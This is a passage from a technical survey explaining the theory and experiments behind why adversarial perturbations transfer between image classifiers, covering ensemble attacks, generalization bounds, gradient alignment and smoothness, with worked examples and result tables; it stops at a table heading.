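In 2020, Bose and colleagues tested the game with neural networks as both players. Their generator encodes an image, draws a random category that may act as the attack's target, and outputs a perturbation within the budget. They trained it jointly with a *representative classifier* from F. The generator's gradient steps raised the classification loss, and the classifier's steps lowered it. The attacker then applied the generator to new images without access to the target classifier.

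In the first test on CIFAR-10, the attacker knew that the target was a ResNet-18 but did not have its training data. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03125, about 8/255, the generator succeeded 87.0% of the time against unseen ResNet-18s, compared with 84.0% for the best of four earlier transfer attacks. On MNIST, the generator and the best of the four both succeeded 89.5% of the time.

The next two tests measured the target's error over all images, including those it misclassified without an attack. "Ensemble" in the table means that the target's training data included attacks computed on other networks.

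| Target on CIFAR-10 | Error without an attack | Best earlier attack | Adversarial example game |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, attacked from ResNet-18 | 11.2% | 77.4% | 93.8% |
| Wide ResNet, attacked from VGG-16 | 6.8% | 58.8% | 85.2% |
| ResNet-18, ensemble adversarial training | 16.8% | 33.1% | 52.2% |
| Network adversarially trained with PGD | 12.9% | 17.2% | 21.6% |

The attack added only 8.7 percentage points to the PGD-trained network's error rate. This was twice what the best earlier attack added, but the network still classified nearly 80% of the images correctly.

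The exchange theorem doesn't cover these experiments, as Bose and colleagues acknowledge. Networks of a fixed architecture don't form a convex class, because averaging the outputs of two ResNet-18s gives an ensemble, not another ResNet-18. The generator is also a network, so it can't represent every measurable function. Nobody has shown that the alternating gradient steps converge to an equilibrium in such a game. Bose and colleagues argue that networks can still approximate an equilibrium, because they can approximate any function and their outputs form an almost convex set.

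The attacker's guarantee, however, does not depend on the exchange, because no classifier in F can have a loss below the inner minimum. In practice, the attacker lacks a way to compute that minimum. Training finds one classifier that does fairly well on the altered inputs, but a better one may exist, so the representative classifier's loss is only an upper bound on the F-entropy. An incomplete search over classifiers therefore makes the attack look stronger than it is. An incomplete search over U(x) has the opposite effect.

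The transport bounds suggest that the difference can be large. At a budget of 0.03125, the lowest possible error was zero for the pairs of CIFAR-10 classes that both groups examined, and both reported similar results for other pairs. If no two training images from different classes can be altered into the same image, some classifier labels every altered training image correctly, and an attacker who must account for all classifiers cannot guarantee any errors. The 87.0% success rate must then come from the limits of ResNet-18s or from how they are trained.

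Bose and colleagues account for the second possibility in their final objective by adding λ times the representative classifier's loss on unaltered reference data. This term favors classifiers that do well on ordinary inputs. The attacker then maximizes (1 + λ) times the F-entropy of a mixture, with weight 1/(1 + λ) on the altered data and λ/(1 + λ) on the reference data. The most effective attacks required a positive λ. The added term brings the representative classifier closer to the targets an attacker is likely to meet, which are seldom the best defenders in their class. However, the objective still takes a minimum over F, whereas an attacker might prefer an average over likely targets.

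## Attacking a sample of models: transfer as generalization

An attacker who prepares for the best classifier in a class may never face that classifier. If she cares about her average success over her likely targets, she can treat the models she owns as a sample of those targets. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* for *ensemble attacks*, which compute one perturbation on several source models at once. They exchange the usual roles of data and models, so that the source models are the training examples, the attacker fits the altered input to them, and unseen models are the test set.

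### Transferability error

Fix an input x with label y, and let Q be a distribution from which both source and target models come. The population risk of an altered input x′ is its expected loss over all models,

L(x′) = E[ ℓ(f(x′), y) ], with f drawn from Q,

and its empirical risk is its average loss over the N source models,

L̂(x′) = (1/N)·Σᵢ ℓ(fᵢ(x′), y).

The attacker wants a high loss. Let x\* be the point in U(x) with the highest population risk and x̂ the point with the highest empirical risk. She would like to use x\*, but she can only compute x̂. The *transferability error* is the loss she gives up:

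TE = L(x\*) − L(x̂).

TE is never negative. Since L(x̂) = L(x\*) − TE, an attack can transfer badly either because no input in U(x) fools many models, or because one does and the attacker picked another.

Suppose the attacker chooses among 1,001 perturbations, one of which fools 90% of all models while the rest fool 60% each, independently of one another. With three source models, about 216 of the weaker perturbations fool all three, so she will almost certainly pick one of those. Her success rate is then 100% on the source models and 60% on new models, and the transferability error under the zero-one loss is 0.3. With 64 source models, she will nearly always pick the best perturbation, because it fools about 58 of them and the most successful of the others fools only about 51.

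To bound the transferability error in general, Yao and colleagues compare the two risks. Adding and subtracting the empirical risks gives

TE = [L(x\*) − L̂(x\*)] + [L̂(x\*) − L̂(x̂)] + [L̂(x̂) − L(x̂)].

The middle bracket is at most zero because x̂ maximizes L̂. Each of the others is at most the largest gap between the two risks, so

TE ≤ 2·max over x′ of |L(x′) − L̂(x′)|.

The same argument justifies ERM, except that ERM takes a minimum instead of a maximum. The earlier sample sizes also apply, so if an attacker chooses among 1,000 perturbations, 2,120 independent source models are enough to keep every gap within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Her transferability error is then at most 0.1.

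The proof assumes that the attacker finds the exact maximum of L̂. A gradient attack may not reach it. The middle bracket can then be positive, and the bound grows by the difference between the maximum and the value the attack reached.

### Vulnerability and diversity

For the squared loss (f(x′) − y)², the population risk splits into two parts. Let f̄(x′) be the average output over all models, and write

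f(x′) − y = [f(x′) − f̄(x′)] + [f̄(x′) − y].

When we square this and average over models, the cross term vanishes, because f(x′) − f̄(x′) averages to zero. What remains is

L(x′) = (f̄(x′) − y)² + Var f(x′).

Yao and colleagues call the first term *vulnerability* and the second *diversity*. Substituting them into the definition gives

TE = L(x\*) − vulnerability − diversity,

with both terms taken at x̂. It is the bias–variance decomposition of ordinary statistics, except that the attacker wants both terms to be large. Yao and colleagues conclude that she should choose source models that are both strong and diverse, while acknowledging that she usually can't maximize the two at once.

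I would be wrong to read the formula as a recipe, however, since the variance in it belongs to the population Q.

Adding varied source models changes that variance only by changing which x̂ the attacker finds. The best attack may also leave no diversity in the models' outputs. If outputs lie between −1 and 1 and average m, their variance is at most 1 − m². With a label of +1, the population risk is therefore at most (1 − m)² + 1 − m² = 2 − 2m. This bound is largest at m = −1, where every model outputs −1 and the variance is zero.

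Expected loss is also a poor guide to the success rate. The table shows three possible sets of outputs from three equally likely models. The label is +1, so a negative output is an error.

| Outputs | Mean loss | Vulnerability | Diversity | Models fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 0 | 3 |
| −2, 0.5, 0.5 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.39 | 1 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 0 |

An attacker who maximizes mean squared loss prefers the second row to the first, although it fools one model instead of three. Squared loss also penalizes the outputs in the third row, where the models are right but overshoot the label.

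Limiting the outputs to the range from −1 to 1 restores a weak connection between the mean loss and the attack's success rate. A correct prediction then has a loss of at most 1 and a wrong one at most 4, so a mean loss of L implies a success rate of at least (L − 1)/3. A mean loss of 3.17 guarantees a success rate of at least 72%, but a mean loss of 1.21 guarantees only 7%, even though the actual rate may be 100%.

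Yao and colleagues prove a similar split for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which equals cross-entropy when the label is certain. The normalized geometric mean of the models' probabilities replaces the average output, and the models' average divergence from that mean replaces the variance. Cross-entropy doesn't penalize correct predictions for overshooting, but one badly fooled model can dominate the average. If three two-class models assign probabilities of 0.001, 0.6 and 0.6 to the true label, the mean loss is 2.64 and one model is wrong. If all three assign it 0.45, the mean loss is only 0.80 and all three are wrong.

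### How many source models are enough?

An attacker rarely chooses from a finite list, so Yao and colleagues bound the gap between the two risks with a version of Rademacher complexity. Each source model gets a random sign σᵢ of +1 or −1, and

R_N = E[ max over x′ of (1/N)·Σᵢ σᵢ·ℓ(fᵢ(x′), y) ].

The ordinary version sums over examples and maximizes over classifiers, whereas this one sums over models and maximizes over inputs. If every subset of the source models has an input that fools exactly the models in that subset, then R_N is one half under the zero-one loss. In that case, fooling all the sources is no evidence that an input will fool other models. The dual VC dimension, which also determined how many classifiers a robust learner must combine in a vote, limits how large a set of models can have this property.

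For linear models the calculation is short. Suppose every input has Euclidean length at most B, every weight vector has length at most C, and the loss changes no faster than the score. Then R_N is at most the expected maximum of x′·(1/N)Σᵢσᵢwᵢ, which is B/N times the expected length of Σᵢσᵢwᵢ. The signs are independent, so the cross terms in the squared length cancel on average, leaving at most N·C². It follows that

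R_N ≤ B·C/√N.

The bound is tighter for an attacker restricted to a ball around x. The contribution of x averages to zero over the random signs, so the budget r can replace B. A smaller budget therefore leaves less room to overfit the source models, but it also lowers the highest loss the attacker can achieve.

For networks with l layers, the bound becomes (√(2l·ln 2) + 1)·B·T/√N, where T is the product, over layers, of the largest weight-matrix norm among the source models. The bound shrinks with more source models or smaller weights, but it can be very large. For example, it is about 20,000 for 18 three-layer models when each weight matrix has norm 10 and the inputs have norm 28.

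The full theorem adds a term for the luck of the draw. If the source models are independent and the loss is at most β, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

TE ≤ 4·R_N + √( (36β²/N)·ln(4√2/δ) ).

With 18 models, β = 1 and δ = 0.05, the second term alone is 3.1, although the transferability error cannot exceed 1. The term drops below 1 only at 171 models, and reaches 0.1 at about 17,000. The theorem gives a reason to expect that more source models help, but its bound is too large to be useful for any ensemble that attackers use.

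Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, derived a faster rate for independent source models. As N grows, x̂ approaches x\* at a rate of 1/√N, and because the loss is flat near a smooth peak, the loss given up by using x̂ instead of x\* shrinks like 1/N. These rates apply to very large N and assume that the peak lies inside U(x), whereas attacks that use their whole budget end on the edge.

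### Dependence among source models

Yao and colleagues do not require the source models to be independent. Their general bound contains a *Hellinger integral*, which compares the joint distribution P of the N models with the distribution P₀ that they would have if each were drawn separately. For one common choice of its parameter, it is

H = Σ P(a)²/P₀(a),

where a runs over all combinations of N models. It equals 1 for independent models and grows with dependence. In the bound above, √H multiplies the 4√2 inside the logarithm.

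Suppose each model has t equally likely settings of its weights and k of the N models are copies of others. Then H = t^k, and the second term of the bound becomes

√( 18β²·(k/N)·ln t + (36β²/N)·ln(4√2/δ) ).

This still approaches zero if k grows more slowly than N, but if half the models are copies, it never falls below 2.5 for β = 1, even when t is only 2. Yet if each distinct model appears twice, the average over N models equals the average over N/2 independent ones, so the sampling error approaches zero. The Hellinger term can therefore greatly exaggerate how much dependence increases the sampling error.

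Yao and colleagues argue that source models are dependent because models trained for similar tasks tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. But independently drawn models can also fail on the same inputs. If nearly every model in the population mislabels a blurred image, two networks trained separately will probably both mislabel it. Sources are dependent when, for example, an attacker fine-tunes several of them from one pretrained network that she happened to download.

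In this theory, "diversity" means the variance of the outputs at x̂ in the decomposition, but independence between the models' parameters in the bound. Models drawn independently from a narrow population have a Hellinger integral of 1, so they are diverse in the second sense, but their outputs have low variance. Evidence that one kind of diversity is useful is therefore not evidence that the other is.

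### What the experiments show

Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks on each of the image data sets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They combined six architectures (fully connected or convolutional, each with one to three layers), three ways of transforming the training images, and three strengths of weight decay, which penalizes large weights. They targeted a ResNet-18 using MI-FGSM, a version of the iterated gradient-sign attack that carries momentum from one step to the next.

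Over 20 steps, the success rate and the loss rose together on all three data sets. The variance was about ten times smaller than the loss. It rose and then fell on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it kept rising for the fully connected networks, but for the convolutional networks its direction depended on the weight decay.

In a second experiment, the success rate rose as the number of source models increased to as many as 18. On CIFAR-10, diversity sometimes fell as models were added, but it was about 100 times smaller than vulnerability. These results support using more source models, but they give little support to diversity, meaning output variance, as an explanation for transfer, because nearly all of the loss came from vulnerability.

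The effect of model complexity was mixed. When Yao and colleagues capped the norm of each weight vector, average accuracy under attack was 92.1% with a cap of 0.1, 77.9% with a cap of 1, and 80.5% with a cap of 5. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack, so the moderate cap worked best. The bound on R_N would be lowest with the tightest cap, but it covers only the transferability error. Attacks on networks too constrained to learn the task well may work poorly against the target, even if they overfit those networks very little.

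### Do sources and targets come from the same distribution?

The theory assumes a common distribution Q, but these experiments don't test that assumption. A ResNet-18 is not a random draw from a collection of small networks. Yao and colleagues also report an ImageNet experiment with three source models that shows the gap between the sources and other targets. The table gives the success rates of MI-FGSM.

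| Model | Role | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | source | 99.9% |
| Inception-V3 | source | 97.5% |
| Visformer | source | 88.9% |
| MobileNetV2 | unseen | 76.8% |
| Swin-T | unseen | 66.7% |
| ResNet-50 | unseen | 66.0% |
| PiT-B | unseen | 53.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | unseen | 37.3% |

The average falls from 95.4% on the sources to 60.1% on the unseen models. With only three sources, some of this fall could be ordinary overfitting, which would occur even if all eight models came from one distribution. An attacker can separate overfitting from a difference between the source and target populations by computing the attack on two sources and testing it on the third. If all the models came from one distribution, the third source would be as good a test as a new target, so any further drop on real targets suggests that the populations differ.

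Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, reject the assumption for attackers without access to the target. Their example is a ResNet-50 source and a ViT target, which may share training data but differ in architecture and training. They write the expected failure of an attack on the target population as

failure on targets = failure on sources + (failure on targets − failure on sources),

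and bound the bracket by the largest such difference over all inputs that work well against the source population. Restricting the comparison to those inputs makes sense, because the attacker would not send the others. But in its simplest form the bound does little more than name the quantity she needs. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that she can't compute it without the target models.

For the first term they use a PAC-Bayes bound, which controls the average loss over altered inputs drawn at random near the chosen one. It favors *flat* solutions, which still fool the source models after a further small change. The bound also depends on the number of input coordinates. For a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, with the radius of the further change equal to the budget, its confidence term falls below 1 only with more than 26,000 source models.

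Yao and colleagues suggest that Q could be the distribution of all models with low error, which would include both ResNets and transformers. Broadening the population this way does not make the attacker's collection a random sample of it, and the target may not be a random draw either. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) studies such a population, the set of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. It describes an experiment that attacked the best model and then searched the set for the model that did best on the altered data. As the attack grew stronger, the chosen model resembled the attacked model less. A defender who can choose a model from the population may therefore do much better than one who uses an average member.

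Transfer within one family of models can be high even from a single source. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports an attack that caused 2,336 errors on its source model. Four ResNets that were not used to compute the attack made 82% to 91% of the same errors. These percentages cover only inputs that fooled the source, so they are not directly comparable with the ImageNet rates above, but they fit the idea that similar models form a population of their own.

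*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also finds that perturbations transfer between systems made robust in similar ways, and that a high transfer rate can result from the choice of source model alone. A comparison of two attack methods should therefore use the same source models.

### More models, different models or a better search

Attackers can enlarge their sample of models in several ways. Wang and colleagues describe attacks that average the probabilities, logits or losses of several source models, and others that produce many models from one. One method continues training a network at a high learning rate and attacks the intermediate versions. Another samples from an approximate Bayesian distribution over the network's weights. These samples take little computation to produce, but they come from a narrow population around the original network. In their benchmark,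 ensemble attacks consistently did well against convolutional networks, but their results against transformers were less predictable.

Liu and colleagues varied the number of source models from 1 to 64, across many architectures, and attacked seven other networks with targeted perturbations at r = 8/255. The success rate over all altered images rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of sources, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points, a pattern that must end before the rate reaches 100%. They state that their models do not strictly satisfy the independence assumption of their theorem and treat the logarithmic rule as an empirical finding.

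They also found that using more source models makes the search harder. With MI-FGSM, the gradients of many models increasingly cancelled one another, and their average shrank towards zero. Methods that reduce the variance of the gradients or seek directions shared across the models avoided this problem. The problem may explain a disagreement that Yao and colleagues describe, in which some researchers try to increase diversity among source models and others try to reduce it. The second group mostly reduces differences between gradients during the search. An attacker can do that with a varied set of models, and so get a more representative sample without stalling the search.

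A better search can matter more than a few extra models. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) uses three image encoders to attack multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. Its success rate was 81.4% with all three encoders and 60.0% in the single-source variant, while an earlier method reached 46.2% with three. The new attack randomly switches off parts of each encoder, and it worked best when this randomness increased moderately during the search. Other schedules lowered the success rate to between 72.7% and 75.8%.

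Variety among the target models helps the defender. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny explains that as the members of an ensemble become more diverse, fewer perturbations fool most of them, and presents a training method that reduces transfer between members. This is consistent with the attacker's use of diversity, because a varied set of source models can help the attacker get closer to L(x\*), the best loss any single input can achieve on average, even though variety among the targets lowers L(x\*) itself.

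### Generalizing to new inputs

An attack can also fail to generalize from the inputs used to develop it to new ones. Wang and Farnia (2023) studied this in *On the Role of Generalization in Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, using the game from the previous section. Let g be a rule that alters any input. Its transfer score S(g) is the lowest expected loss that any target in a class F achieves on the altered data. When the loss is cross-entropy, this score is the F-entropy. Replacing the expectation with an average over n training inputs gives Ŝ(g), and the generalization error of the attack is Ŝ(g) − S(g).

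The training score is on average too low for a rule fixed in advance, like the least error computed on a sample of images, but it may be too high if the attacker has tuned the rule to the same inputs. Wang and Farnia therefore bound the error for every rule that a source network in their class can produce. They replace the fixed budget with a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of the perturbation, so that each network produces exactly one rule. The best perturbation is unique if λ is large enough compared with how quickly the loss gradient changes.

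With probability at least 1 − δ, the generalization error is then at most of order

c·√(ln(1/δ)/n) + (B + K/λ)·(R_F + K·R_H/τ²)·ln n·ln m / n.

Here c is the largest possible loss, B bounds the norm of the whole data matrix, m is the largest dimension of any weight matrix, and τ measures how far λ exceeds the required minimum. K bounds how quickly the source network's output can change, and R_F and R_H measure the capacity of the targets and of the source. Since B usually grows like √n, the bound shrinks roughly like 1/√n. K and R_H depend on the largest singular value of each of the source's weight matrices, which is the most that the matrix can stretch a vector. Limiting these values, a form of *Lipschitz regularization*, therefore tightens the bound.

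Wang and Farnia tested this and early stopping on adversarially trained source networks. They trained sources and targets on separate halves of the training data and counted only test images that the target had classified correctly before the attack. The table shows results for PGD attacks on VGG-16. The accuracy gap is the source's training accuracy minus its test accuracy, in percentage points.

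| Data set and source | Method | Source's accuracy gap | Success against VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Inception | Lipschitz regularization | 50.8 → 25.8 | 10.4% → 15.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Inception | Early stopping | 51.7 → 7.3 | 12.7% → 19.8% |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | Lipschitz regularization | 78.9 → 60.1 | 22.9% → 32.3% |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | Early stopping | 76.4 → 9.1 | 25.2% → 29.4% |
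| SVHN, Inception | Lipschitz regularization | 34.2 → 11.5 | 19.3% → 33.9% |
| SVHN, Inception | Early stopping | 34.1 → 5.7 | 20.7% → 29.8% |

Both methods improved transfer in every case, which makes them useful to an attacker who trains her own source. The evidence that they work by improving generalization is weaker. On CIFAR-100, early stopping nearly closed the source's accuracy gap but raised the success rate by only 4.2 points, while regularization left most of the gap and raised the success rate by 9.4 points. Regularization also makes the source smoother, which may itself help transfer. The theorem is about the attack's generalization error, but the experiments measured the source network's.

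The success rates on the five unseen ImageNet models average 60.1%, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. If we treat those models as a random sample of targets, the standard error of the average is about 7 points. Testing more images would barely reduce that error, so a more precise estimate requires more models.

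## One source and one target: gradient alignment and smoothness

An attacker with a single source model can't estimate anything about a population of models. Her success depends on how closely that model resembles the target near the input she alters. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) reduced that resemblance to the angle between the two models' gradients. This formula is a first-order approximation, and later work on smoothness and flatness addresses what it omits.

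### How much of an attack carries over

Let g_s be the gradient of the source's loss at x, and g_t the gradient of the target's loss. An attacker with a Euclidean budget r who treats the source's loss as linear moves x a distance r in the direction of g_s. The target's loss then rises by roughly the inner product of this move with g_t:

increase in the target's loss ≈ r·(g_s·g_t)/‖g_s‖ = r·‖g_t‖·cos θ,

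where θ is the angle between the gradients. A direct attack on the target would follow g_t and gain r·‖g_t‖, so cos θ is the share of the direct attack's effect that survives the transfer.

Suppose both models are linear, with source weights w = (2, −1) and target weights v = (1, 0.5). Their inner product is 1.5 and the product of their lengths is 2.5, so the cosine is 0.6. The input x = (1, 1) has label +1, and the target gives it a score of 1.5. A direct attack lowers this score by 1.12 per unit of distance and flips the prediction once the distance exceeds 1.34. The transferred attack has to move x 1/0.6 times as far, a distance of 2.24, which takes it to (−1, 2).

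The source's prediction flips much earlier, at a distance of 0.45. An attacker who stops there has lowered the target's score only from 1.5 to 1.2. This is why Demontis and colleagues use attacks that maximize the loss within the budget instead of making the smallest change that flips the source's prediction.

The cosine is the right measure only for Euclidean budgets. If the attacker can change every coordinate by up to r, she follows the signs of the source's weights and lowers the target's score by 0.5r, a third of the 1.5r that a direct attack achieves. If r limits the sum of the absolute changes, she changes only the first coordinate, which works as well as a direct attack because the target is also most sensitive to that coordinate. For the same two models, the transferred attack therefore achieves a third, 60% or all of the direct attack's effect, depending on whether r limits the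 change to each coordinate, the Euclidean length of the change or the sum of the absolute changes.

Even a small cosine can be useful in high dimensions. On an image of 784 pixels, an attacker whose source has a cosine of 0.2 needs five times the direct budget, while one who uses random noise typically needs about 28 times.

### Three measures and their tests

Demontis and colleagues proposed three quantities for explaining transfer:

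- *Size of the target's input gradient.* This is ‖g_t‖, measured in the norm that matches the attacker's budget. It limits how much any attack can raise the target's loss, to first order.
- *Gradient alignment.* This is cos θ, averaged over unaltered test inputs.
- *Variability of the source's loss.* This is the variance of the source's loss at a given input when one retrains the source on fresh samples from the same distribution. If it is large, the attack may have found a local optimum that exists only for one training set.

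Multiplying a linear classifier's weights by ten makes its gradient ten times longer, but it also multiplies the margin by ten and leaves every prediction unchanged. Demontis and colleagues therefore compare gradient size and variability only between models trained with the same algorithm, though alignment can be compared across algorithms.

They tested the measures on two tasks. The first was telling handwritten 8s from 9s, with 5,900 training images for the target and a separate 5,900 for the source. The second was detecting malicious Android apps in the DREBIN data set, where the attacker could add up to 30 features to an app. They used linear SVMs, SVMs with curved boundaries, logistic and ridge classifiers, small neural networks and random forests. Each classifier had a simple, strongly regularized version and a complex one.

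Simple targets had smaller gradients and were harder to attack directly, while attacks from simple sources transferred better. The significance tests imply that the simple source did better in at least nine of ten repetitions on both tasks, for every algorithm except random forests, which gradient attacks can't use as sources. On the digits, simple sources worked nearly as well when trained on only 20% of their training data. The more variable a source's loss, the worse its attacks transferred.

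Alignment correlated significantly with two outcomes. The first was the similarity between the perturbations computed on the source and on the target. This is weak evidence, because for linear models and Euclidean budgets each perturbation is just a rescaled gradient. The second, which is a better test, was the target's error rate under the transferred attack divided by its error rate under a direct attack. Under the formula, this ratio should rise with the cosine, and it did.

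An attacker without access to the target can't compute the cosine, so she can only follow the general advice to choose a simple source. An evaluator with access to both models can compute the cosine quickly without running an attack, but still needs the target's gradient size and margin to turn it into a success rate.

A target can be vulnerable even if it has no useful gradient. Random forests have none, yet small attacks computed on other models fooled them on the digits. In one tree, a node checked whether a pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The forests were much more robust on DREBIN, where an attack changes only a few features and rarely affects enough trees to change the forest's prediction.

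### Shared directions and close boundaries

The gradient is the best direction of attack, but others may also work. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) counts how many mutually orthogonal directions do. The squared cosines between a gradient and any set of orthogonal directions add up to at most 1, so at most 1/a² of these directions can have a cosine of a or more. If the attacker can move the input five times as far as is needed to flip the prediction along the gradient, any direction with a cosine of at least 1/5 is enough, and up to 25 orthogonal directions can meet that condition.

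Tramèr and colleagues trained two fully connected networks on MNIST and, with a Euclidean perturbation budget of 5, found an average of 44 orthogonal directions that fooled the source, 25 of which also fooled the target. Random perturbations from the span of these directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, about 15 directions fooled the source and only two of them also fooled the target, though random perturbations from the span still fooled the target 63% of the time.

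They also measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries. Starting from a test image and moving in the adversarial direction, they reached the source network's boundary after an average distance of 1.64. The boundary of an ordinary target network was 0.32 from the source's, and that of an adversarially trained target was 0.63 from it. Even in the second case, an average distance of about 2.3 therefore reaches both boundaries, which is less than half the allowed perturbation. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were also close in random directions and in directions towards another class.

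Some perturbations don't require a source model. An accurate linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s has to give some weight to the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. Tramèr and colleagues shifted each image a distance of 4 along this difference, towards the other class.

| Classifier | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
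| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

They proved that such a shift fools a more complex classifier with positive probability if the classifier's internal features roughly preserve the shift's direction. The condition held for all of these classifiers except the convolutional network, which still misclassified 24% of the shifted images.

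### A task on which attacks do not transfer

Two accurate but vulnerable models don't necessarily share adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues constructed a counterexample from the same 3s and 7s. On the original images, attacks transferred between a linear and a quadratic classifier more than 60% of the time. They then altered two pixels near the center of every image, giving them opposite signs in 3s and equal signs in 7s. The product of the two pixels now determines the class, but neither pixel is informative alone, so only the quadratic classifier can use the change.

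Each classifier remained easy to attack directly, the linear one with the usual gradient attack and the quadratic one by flipping the sign of a central pixel, but neither perturbation fooled the other model. The two gradients are concentrated on different pixels, so their cosine in the first-order formula is close to zero. Combining the perturbations fools both classifiers. The example fits the earlier theorem of Fawzi and colleagues, which guarantees that a shared perturbation exists but not that an attacker with access to only one model will find it.

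The counterexample is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real data set behaves this way. But it rules out a general theorem that derives transfer from accuracy and vulnerability alone.

### Why transfer is not symmetric

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, found large differences between how well attacks transfer from one model to another and how well they transfer in the reverse direction. Similarity between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't explain transfer completely. The table gives success rates for a five-step gradient attack with r = 15/255 on ImageNet images that every model classified correctly before the attack.

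| Source | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | VGG-13 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | – | 43.4% | 58.0% | 49.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 57.2% | – | 41.6% | 46.9% |
| VGG-13 | 26.8% | 10.8% | – | 15.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 63.8% | 50.7% | 58.7% | – |

Attacks transferred from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 58.7% of the time, but from VGG-13 to DenseNet-121 only 15.9% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that similar decision boundaries can't fully explain why attacks transfer.

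The first-order formula allows some asymmetry, because the target's gradient and margin also matter. In the linear example, an attacker who uses v as the source flips w at a distance of 0.75, while one who uses w as the source needs 2.24 to flip v. With r = 1, the attack therefore transfers only from v to w, although the cosine is 0.6 in both directions. With a limit on each coordinate, the share of the attack that survives can also depend on the direction. For weights (3, −1) and (1, 0.5), a third survives when the first is the source and half when the second is.

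But a difference between the targets explains little of the gap in the table. If VGG-13 were much easier to fool than DenseNet-121, other sources would also succeed much more often against it. ResNet-18 did only 9 percentage points better against VGG-13 than against DenseNet-121, and ResNet-101 did 5 points worse. VGG-13 is instead a poor source for every network outside its own family, though its attacks on the closely related VGG-16 succeeded 90.7% of the time.

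Wu and colleagues trace poor transfer partly to rough loss surfaces. When the source's gradient varies erratically from point to point, an attacker who follows it adapts to details of the source that the target doesn't share. Taking five steps instead of one raised the success rate from 47.6% to 58.7% for attacks built on DenseNet-121 and tested on VGG-13, but lowered it from 19.1% to 15.9% in the reverse direction. They propose averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input, which improved transfer on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

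Depth can also make a source worse. On MNIST, one-step attacks from a network with no hidden layers succeeded against deeper networks 63% to 64% of the time, while attacks from a network with eight hidden layers succeeded against shallower ones only 29% to 31% of the time. This agrees with Demontis and colleagues' advice to use simple sources, as long as the source is accurate. On ImageNet, the best sources had low test error and relatively few parameters.

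### Bounds that allow for curvature

The first-order formula is exact for linear models, but a network's gradient changes as the input moves. A loss is *β-smooth* if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. The formula's error is then at most βr²/2. With ‖g_t‖ = 1, a cosine of 0.6 and β = 1, an attack with r = 0.5 raises the target's loss by 0.3, with an error of at most 0.125. At r = 1.2 the possible error equals the estimated gain, so the formula no longer guarantees an increase.

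*TRS* turns this kind of estimate into bounds on the probability that both models are right before the attack and both wrong after it. The versions given here are for targeted attacks. Let S_min be the lowest cosine between the two models' loss gradients at any input and for any label. For an attack that always succeeds on the source, the probability of transfer is at least

1 − (e_s + e_t) − ( r − a_s + r·√(2 − 2·S_min) ) / (r − a_t),

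provided that r exceeds a_t. Here e_s and e_t are the models' ordinary error rates. Every successful attack moves the input at least a_s along the source's gradient, and a move of a_t along the target's gradient is enough to fool the target on any input. Both distances include an allowance for curvature. The square root is the distance between two vectors of length 1 whose cosine is S_min, so it measures how far the attack can miss the target's best direction.

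Even under ideal conditions, this bound is high only when the models are very similar. Suppose neither model makes ordinary errors, the attack uses its whole budget along the source's gradient (a_s = r), and the target needs almost no perturbation (a_t = 0). The bound is then 1 − √(2 − 2·S_min). It is 86% for a cosine of 0.99, 55% for 0.9 and 11% for 0.6, and it reaches zero at 0.5. Because S_min is a minimum over all inputs, a single input where the gradients point in opposite directions makes the bound useless, even if they agree everywhere else.

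*TRS* also proves an upper bound. If no gradient is longer than B, the probability of transfer is at most

(L_s + L_t) / ( ℓ_min − r·B·(1 + √((1 + S_max)/2)) − β·r² ),

where L_s and L_t are the models' expected losses on unaltered data, S_max is the highest cosine between their gradients, and ℓ_min is the lowest loss that either model has for the attacker's chosen label on any input before the attack. The bound holds only while the denominator is positive. The square root comes from geometry: if two gradients have cosine S, no direction can have a cosine above √((1 + S)/2) with both. For orthogonal gradients this is 0.71, so an attacker who knows both models can still achieve 71% of the full first-order effect on each.

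With expected losses of 0.1, ℓ_min = 3, and B = β = 1, the upper bound at r = 0.5 is 10.5% for orthogonal gradients and 11.4% for identical ones, so alignment hardly matters. At r = 1, the bound is 68% for orthogonal gradients, but for identical ones the denominator is zero and the bound is undefined. If either model already confidently assigns even one input to the attacker's label, ℓ_min is close to zero and the bound does not apply at any useful budget.

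So neither bound can predict a success rate for ordinary networks. But they do suggest that to keep the members of an ensemble from sharing adversarial examples, a defender should make them smooth as well as give them orthogonal gradients. Two wavy decision boundaries can run side by side and still be at right angles to each other almost everywhere. Their gradients are then orthogonal, but an attack that crosses one boundary soon crosses the other.

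*TRS* tested this by training ensembles with different penalties and attacking each whole ensemble with 50 steps of PGD. The table gives accuracy under attack.

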